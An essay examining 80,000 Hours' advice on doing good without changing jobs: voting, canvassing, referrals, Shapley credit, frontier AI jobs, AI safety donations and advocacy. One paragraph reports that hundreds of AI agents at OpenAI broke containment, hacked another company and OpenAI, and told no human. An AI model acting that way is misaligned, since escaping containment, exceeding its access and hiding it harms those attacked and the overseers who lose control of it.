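The estimate also assumes that the winner keeps the promise. A president needs Congress to approve spending, and Brennan cites research finding that parties and candidates have little effect on policy. 80,000 Hours replies that budgets are hard to change but that changes tend to last. Its best example is PEPFAR, George W. Bush's programme of HIV treatment in Africa, which probably would not have happened under another president and likely prevented several million deaths. But 80,000 Hours chose PEPFAR for its size, so it is weak evidence about the average campaign promise.

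Finally, $187,000 of government spending isn't equivalent to giving $187,000 to an excellent charity. The money has to come from taxes, borrowing or other programmes, and aid budgets pay for many things besides cheap life-saving treatment. 80,000 Hours makes a similar allowance in its full analysis by supposing that $1 given to the best charity could do as much good as $100 given to people in the donor's own country. A vote worth $100,000 to fellow citizens would then match a $1,000 donation to that charity.

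The estimate depends heavily on these premises. Suppose, for example, that the voter is 75% likely to choose correctly, the promise has an even chance of being kept, and a dollar of extra aid does a tenth as much good as a dollar given to one of GiveWell's top charities. The chapter's range of $18,700 to $187,000 then falls to the equivalent of donating about $470 to $4,700 to those charities.

That is still an excellent return on an hour. One reader asked Chappell about a cook who could work paid overtime until the polls closed and donate the wages. The cook should probably vote in a contested state, since an hour's overtime pays far less than $470, but in a safe state working and donating would clearly do more good.

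If the voter needs a 40-hour week of research to reach 75%, the return falls to between $12 and $117 an hour. At the lower end, an average graduate could do more good by working the extra hours and donating the pay. 80,000 Hours similarly thinks that voting often makes sense for people who already follow politics, but that those who would follow it only to do good may have better uses for their time.

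### Canvassing, petitions and town halls

80,000 Hours extends the argument from voting to petitioning representatives, attending town hall meetings and getting other people to vote. Like voting, these activities offer a small chance of a large effect. But only voting has a fixed rule for how individual actions determine the result, so experiments are needed to estimate the chance for the others.

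Researchers have run many experiments on voter turnout. Before the November 1998 election, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive non-partisan reminders in person, by phone or by post, or no reminder. Home visits raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Letters had a small effect and phone calls had none.

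An effect of nine percentage points means one extra vote for every 11 successful conversations. The extra votes help a candidate only if canvassers can find that candidate's supporters, because in an evenly divided area extra voters from both sides cancel out. 80,000 Hours estimates that, with methods shown to work in experiments, gaining an additional vote for a preferred candidate takes $30–100 or a few hours of volunteering. It warns that this estimate is probably too low for big US elections, where campaigns already contact swing voters repeatedly, and cites a figure of $100–1,000 per vote from a 2020 study of television advertising. Personal appeals from friends and family have at least ten times the effect of appeals from strangers.

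Neyman's best guess is that each extra swing-state vote costs $1,000. At that price, donating to a presidential campaign does more good than donating to a top charity if the vote's adjusted value is above $1,000. Most of the $470 to $4,700 range is above that threshold, but a vote is worth that much only if its chance of deciding the election is better than about 1 in 4.7 million. Neyman's early estimate of that chance is high enough for Pennsylvania but too low for a typical swing state. Asking friends in a contested district to vote is a much better option because it costs almost nothing.

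Contacting a legislator can also work. In an experiment reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, constituents contacted a randomly chosen group of Michigan state legislators about a bill. This made the legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. The result is encouraging for people who organise calls, because the outcome of a vote is far easier to change in a state legislature than in a national electorate. But the calls came from an organised campaign on one state bill, and a single letter to a member of Congress on a subject that divides the parties will probably do much less. Neither experiment tested town hall meetings.

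In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Christopher Freiman (2025) doubts that one more person's political effort usually achieves anything. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while a community builds a fence around it. The fence will have far too many builders or far too few, whatever one volunteer does, so the volunteer should work as a lifeguard and save several children. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the extra builder makes no difference. In practice nobody knows how many builders are enough, and a small chance of completing the fence could be worth more than a few rescues. Freiman accepts that political work is sometimes the best option. His example is a useful warning against joining a campaign that is hopeless or already sure to win, and against voting in a safe state.

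### Being a multiplier

People with little money or political influence can still be multipliers by helping others do more. 80,000 Hours' main example is telling someone about a high-impact job. If that person takes the job, 80,000 Hours says, you have done as much good as if you had taken it yourself, and more if they are better suited to it. A note adds that this also depends on what the other person would have done otherwise.

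Suppose Ana tells Ben about a job in which he would do 100 units of good a year. The next-best applicant would have done 70, and Ben gives up 10 by leaving his present work, so his move adds 20. If there was a 60% chance that Ben would have found the job anyway, Ana's expected counterfactual impact is 40% of 20, or 8 units. The gain would be larger if the next-best applicant went on to do something else useful. Eight units is far less than 100, but it is still a lot of good for a five-minute message.

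The chapter's other cases need similar adjustments. One is encouraging colleagues to use an employer's donation-matching scheme. If ten colleagues each claim $500 that the company would otherwise have kept, charities gain $5,000. If the company gives away a fixed sum every year, the colleagues only change which charities receive it. The gain also depends on whether the colleagues choose charities as good as the ones the organiser would have chosen.

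Saving a famous scientist an hour of administration creates an hour of research only if the scientist uses it for research and the helper needs no supervision. And if the laboratory could easily hire an assistant for $25 an hour, an hour of free help saves it only $25. Help is worth more when money can't easily replace it, such as when a friend looks after the scientist's children at short notice.

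### Sharing the credit

Now suppose that Ben would never have heard about the job without Ana. Ana and Ben can each truthfully say that the 20 units would not have happened without them. But if both record 20, adding their records gives 40, which counts the same 20 units twice.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide the credit. It averages what each person adds over every order in which the participants could join. Whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 20, so Ana and Ben each get 10. Nuño Sempere, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, proposed in 2019 that the movement use Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact.

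| Situation and method | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben needed Ana, counterfactual impact | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben needed Ana, Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60% chance Ben finds the job alone, counterfactual impact | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 60% chance Ben finds the job alone, Shapley value | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Shapley values are good for dividing credit but can mislead someone who is deciding what to do. In the 60% case, suppose Ana could do 5 units of good with the time she would spend helping Ben. Her Shapley value for helping is only 4, so if she relied on it, she would not help. But her help adds 8 units in expectation, so the world would be 3 units worse off.

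Counterfactual impact can also mislead people who plan separately. If Ana gives up 15 to recruit Ben and Ben gives up 15 to move, each may see a gain of 20 and go ahead, and together they give up 30 to gain 20. It is more practical to use counterfactual impact when other people's choices are settled, and to compare the total gain with the total given up when they are not. The Shapley calculation also requires estimating what every possible combination of people would have achieved, which is hard for a real career change.

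### Recruiting recruiters

Double counting gets worse as the chain of persuasion grows. If 80,000 Hours persuades Ana to persuade Ben to donate $7,700, and all three record the donation, their records total $23,100 while the charity receives $7,700. A movement that spent most of its effort on recruitment could therefore look successful in its records while doing little for the people it meant to help.

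80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* acknowledges that someone eventually has to do the actual work, and that some multiplier efforts generate less than one year of extra work for each year put in. 80,000 Hours would like perhaps 10–20% of its readers to pursue the approach. To establish that recruitment is worthwhile, recruiters need to show how many people went on to donate or do useful work, and how many would have done so anyway.

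The worry is smaller for people who help others while working an ordinary job. Forwarding a job opening takes minutes and leaves their own work and donations unchanged. Running a local effective altruism group, which the chapter also recommends, can take up many evenings and is worth the time only if some members go on to do more than recruit others.

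## Choosing an employer and supporting AI safety from another job

The chapter describes how to have a large impact "without changing jobs", so its three routes do not include moving to a better employer. This omits an option open to many readers. An accountant or a software engineer can often do nearly the same work for a different organisation, which is a much smaller step than retraining. 80,000 Hours covers this option in later parts of the guide, which are about doing good through the job itself.

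### The same skills at a more effective organisation

80,000 Hours gives most of its advice on employers in Part 6, *Which careers help the most people?*. One of its examples is Jeff Kaufman, who donated heavily from a Google salary before moving to pandemic detection at what is now SecureBio. Kaufman began by writing code and analysing data, but management skills learned at Google later proved more useful, and Kaufman rose to lead the whole project. Kaufman thinks this work does far more good than donating to the project would, because the project is much shorter on talent than on money.

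80,000 Hours also asked organisations it considers impactful how much they would give up in donations to keep key staff. The answers were often in the hundreds of thousands a year, far more than most people could donate. But the question was about people who had already proved themselves. A new hire adds only the difference between their work and the next-best applicant's, so a typical move is worth much less.

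Some people can clearly contribute more by giving money than by volunteering. Instead of volunteering at a soup kitchen, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could work one more hour and pay a low-wage worker for 100 hours in the kitchen.

An employer's social mission is a poor guide to how effective it is. *The effective worker*, an older 80,000 Hours page, warned that many employers with a social purpose have little social impact, and that even a good one may not need a particular applicant's skills. Some companies have more impact, such as Sendwave, which charges migrants about 3% to send money home to Africa, compared with 10% at Western Union. At those rates, customers and their families save about $2.30 for every dollar Sendwave earns in fees.

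### Harmful jobs and frontier AI companies

80,000 Hours thinks most jobs people take in order to donate, such as engineering on Google Maps, are neutral or slightly good. Its advice against harmful jobs is harder to apply to frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) concludes that "it's complicated". A job at one of these companies may be the best option for some readers, but other roles there could be extremely harmful. Koehler (2024) announced a revision under the same title and explained that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about these jobs.

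The case for joining an AI company is strongest for a minority of roles. People who research alignment (making AI systems do what their developents intend), write safety policies or protect models from theft may do better work inside a company, where they have stronger models and more computing power. A careful company can also influence its rivals. Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models responsibly seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Employees also gain credibility. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* cites an OpenAI whistleblower who testified to a Senate committee, but warns that an AI disaster could damage the reputation of people who had worked at these companies.

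The case against working at an AI company is that most jobs there mainly help it build more powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. 80,000 Hours includes business, marketing and design roles in this, so accounting presumably counts too. It also warns that colleagues can change a person's views and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

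80,000 Hours is unconvinced by applicants who argue that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because the person who gets the offer will probably do it better than the runner-up and so cause more harm. This is stricter than its treatment of doctors, where Lewis lowered the estimate of a doctor's impact because another good applicant would have taken their place. The same reasoning should lower the estimate of the harm an AI engineer does. There are still reasons to treat the two differently. Medical schools have a limited number of places, whereas AI companies seem short of talented people, and common-sense morality condemns harmful work even when someone else would do it.

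*Several promising software engineers have asked me* always answers "No" when engineers ask whether they should work at a frontier lab. It argues that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, so speeding up research brings human extinction closer. Anyone who agrees about the danger but still wants to do safety work at a lab has to believe that the work lowers the risk by more than the company's success raises it.

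Recent events support arguments both for and against joining an AI company. In 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI had broken containment and hacked another company and OpenAI itself, and that none of them had tried to tell a human. AI companies clearly need good people working on security and monitoring, but they are building systems they cannot reliably control. The case against joining is much stronger for someone whose role would not be aimed directly at reducing risk.

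### Influence inside an ordinary company

People can also try to change what their current employer does. The School for Moral Ambition's *No, You Don't Have to Quit Your Job* (2025) recommends "intrapreneurship", or starting socially beneficial projects inside an existing organisation. A small change at a very large company could affect a whole industry. The School warns that people who try this can end up just making sure the company meets minimum standards.

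Changing where a company's charity money goes is usually easier than changing its main business. If an employee persuades a company with a $1 million charity budget to move 5% of it to better charities, that redirects $50,000, more than six times what an average graduate gives by donating 10%. The gain is the difference between what the old and new charities achieve with that money. Some companies also give staff paid time for charity work. In the School's example, an expert accountant helps a charity more by doing its bookkeeping than by planting trees.

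The School gives no figures for how often employees succeed, and much depends on their seniority. It also says "there are no impactful jobs, just impactful people in impactful places". One of 80,000 Hours' own examples shows how much the place matters. Frances Kelsey helped keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market by insisting on more tests. She could do this because reviewing the drug was her job at the Food and Drug Administration.

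### The 2025 decision to focus on AI

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2025, it decided to concentrate on helping the world handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms were settled. It kept its other articles online but planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. However, it did not think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

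One commenter objected that newer projects could not quickly replace a careers service with thirteen years of experience and trust, and asked 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name. 80,000 Hours replied that it had to choose how to use its existing staff and website, and that the site did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It added that the career guide would stay. It went ahead with the book because the text was nearly ready and could reach people who had never thought about the impact of their careers.

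Although 80,000 Hours now focuses on AI, it still makes its case to people in ordinary jobs mainly with examples from malaria medicine, cash transfers and foreign aid. These examples are easier to quantify, but they don't show what a donation to AI safety would achieve.

### Todd's advice for people who keep their jobs

Todd gave more specific advice in an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded on 7 May. Todd still thinks changing career has more impact, and says that some people have moved into AI safety within months. The field needs managers, accountants, communicators and lawyers as well as technical researchers. People who get no offers can spend a year or two building useful skills elsewhere. To people who stay in their current job, Todd recommends donating, spreading ideas and building political support.

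Todd told 80,000 Hours that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem still donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Todd accepts that extra money and extra workers can be worth different amounts in different fields, but thinks the gap would have to be extreme to justify working on one problem and donating to another. As an example of what money can do in AI, Todd cites METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures how close AI is to automating AI research. METR had told people it had about "30 amazing projects" but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. More money would help it hire people who could earn huge salaries at AI companies, and pay for computing power for its experiments. Todd doesn't think METR is the best place to donate, only that it disproves the idea that money can't achieve anything in AI.

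Todd thinks spreading ideas may be even more neglected. People talk about AI constantly, but few have understood what is happening and concluded that they should act. Todd says even correcting misconceptions on social media is useful.

The argument for political work starts from the possibility that AI systems will soon do AI research, each generation helping to build a better one. Todd would not want this process to run as fast as it could, and thinks a pause of even a year or two would be very helpful. Companies probably won't pause voluntarily, so governments would have to make them, and would need public support to do it.

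PauseAI campaigns for such a pause, and its list *Take action* includes all three of Todd's routes, along with protests, petitions and flyers. It also suggests asking an employer's management to take a public position, which Todd doesn't mention. Other advice for newcomers starts more gently, with reading about alignment and joining a local group. PauseAI tells campaigners not to hedge by default and to save caveats for questions or footnotes. This may get more attention, but someone who discovers the caveats later may stop trusting the campaigner. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing ideas only with people likely to find them interesting, and taking care not to put anyone off.

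### What a small donor adds

AI safety has no agreed cost per life saved, but it is possible to calculate how effective a donation would need to be to match one to health charities. At $4,000 per life, $1 billion given to health charities saves 250,000 people. To save as many in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by about 1 in 32,000. That is a low bar for anyone who takes such a catastrophe seriously. But no trial can show whether a project meets it, and some projects may increase the risk. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that training models on human feedback, a well-known alignment technique, has arguably sped up AI development.

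Large funders already have a lot of money for AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving has a list of dozens of organisations it would like someone to start, and the hard part is finding founders. It offers new teams $200,000 to $2 million before they have any results, and it recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new research centre. About 21,000 people would have to give $7,700 each to match that grant.

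This suggests that good founders are scarcer than money, but grantmakers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours says that funding for AI safety is growing quickly, but so few people can assess proposals that much of the new money might take years to spend. A small donor can therefore help by funding projects soon, especially ones too small for a large funder to examine. To do this well, donors need to know enough to recognise a good project, and many don't.

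This makes the METR example less convincing. If a large funder would otherwise have filled the gap, a $7,700 gift to METR mostly frees that funder's money for its next-best grant. The gift still does some good, but less than one would expect from the 30 waiting projects. Before giving, a donor could ask METR what it would do with more money and whether anyone else is likely to provide it.

Todd's comparison between working on a problem and donating to it also matters less for someone whose job has nothing to do with AI. That person only needs to compare how much good an extra dollar does in each field. They could reasonably think AI is the more important problem and still give to malaria charities if large funders are covering the best AI projects.

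### Advocacy for AI laws

Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that donors should fund people who draft AI legislation and explain the risks to policymakers. Research reduces risk only if governments or companies act on it. Yet getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research, according to quick estimates, and LinkedIn data suggest there are three times as many governance researchers as advocates.

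Dickens admits that this work has downsides. Slowing AI would delay medical advances, though Dickens thinks the risk of extinction outweighs the delay. Strict rules in one country could hold back careful developers while reckless ones elsewhere carry on, so Dickens prefers global agreements. Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens believes it often has, because talking about AI's importance encouraged people to build it, and so advises campaigners to emphasise the danger. Dickens's own research found that peaceful protests increased public support. This suggests that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though Dickens has no direct evidence for this and knows respected people who disagree.

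Dickens had three months for the review and no background in policy. The best part of the argument is that advocacy gets little money, so a small donor is less likely to duplicate what a large funder would do. But this doesn't show that the extra money will change any laws.

A campaigner also needs something specific to ask for. Dickens suggests several policies but admits to not having thought much about them. The table lists three of them.

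| Policy | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Binding safety policies | Companies must publish safety policies, and the law holds them to what they publish |
| Rules for when to pause | After a set warning sign, companies must stop training bigger systems until they put safeguards in place |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Nobody may build AI that repeatedly improves itself |

The ban targets the process that worries Todd, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Dickens thinks it would not hold back most of the progress people care about, but that someone still has to work out how to implement it. Binding safety policies should be easier to campaign for, though Dickens doesn't think they are strong enough to prevent extinction. People writing letters of support also have reason to consider who would hold the new power. Tom Davidson, a researcher who favours a pause, warned on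 the 80,000 Hours podcast that a president who approved models case by case could allow only the one that served their own interests. Davidson would rather make approval depend on outside auditors whom the president can't fire. A letter asking for that safeguard may be more useful than one that only asks for regulation.

### An accountant's options

Consider an accountant on $77,000 who wants to help with AI safety. The accountant could donate 10%, spend an hour writing to a member of Congress about a bill, or tell a colleague about a finance job at an AI safety organisation. To compare these, suppose that:

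- 500 letters make the member two percentage points more likely to support the bill, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this member's support decides whether it passes, and passing it is worth as much as $1 billion in donations.
- The organisation would give up $50,000 a year in donations to have the colleague instead of the next-best applicant, and there is a 1% chance that the accountant's message leads to a hire that would not have happened otherwise.

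Each letter then has a 1 in 25 million chance of getting the bill passed.

| Option | Cost to the accountant | Expected value, in dollars donated |
|---|---|---|
| Donate 10% | $7,700 a year | $7,700 |
| Write one letter | One hour | $40 |
| Refer one colleague | Ten minutes | $500 for each year the colleague stays |

The inputs for the letter and the referral are invented, and either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The accountant earns $38.50 an hour, so the letter is worth about as much as donating an hour's pay. It is worth more if the member is undecided or sits on a committee that could stop the bill. The referral is the best use of ten minutes, but only if the accountant knows someone suitable. Its value falls if the colleague gives up useful work or donations to move. The referral would need about a 15% chance of success to match one year's donation.

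The accountant can do all three, and for most people in this position the donation will contribute the most. But if the accountant could get the finance job and had the same $50,000 advantage over the next-best applicant, taking it would be worth more than six times the donation, before counting any loss of pay.

### The charge of elitism

Critics within effective altruism have long complained that 80,000 Hours serves a small number of exceptional applicants and discourages everyone else. The jobs it favours are so competitive that most people who aim for them will end up following their backup plans, and critics found little practical advice about those plans. One critic wrote that many friends felt demoralised and hopeless after reading the website.

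80,000 Hours replied that it could either be a broad service that helped a large share of graduates do more good, or work with fewer people to fill the most important skill shortages in the most pressing problems. It chose the second because it expected more impact from a few major career changes, and because plenty of general careers advice already existed. It regretted discouraging readers, but said others had become more motivated and that nobody knew the overall effect. The critic answered that most general careers advice is terrible, so good advice for ordinary applicants is neglected too.

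The reply justifies specialising, but it doesn't help people who go to 80,000 Hours for general advice, as many newcomers to effective altruism do. The 2025 decision narrowed the specialism further. In the 2026 interview, Todd acknowledged that many AI safety jobs have many applicants per place, so the options for people who are turned down matter more. 80,000 Hours now tells readers not to compare themselves with others and to choose the best option on their own "personal list".

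The any-job advice is the part of the guide least open to the charge of elitism, since people can follow it without winning a competitive job. It still favours people with high incomes. Someone who earns $30,000 and gives 10% donates $3,000 a year, well under half of what the average graduate would give at the same rate, and probably misses the money more.
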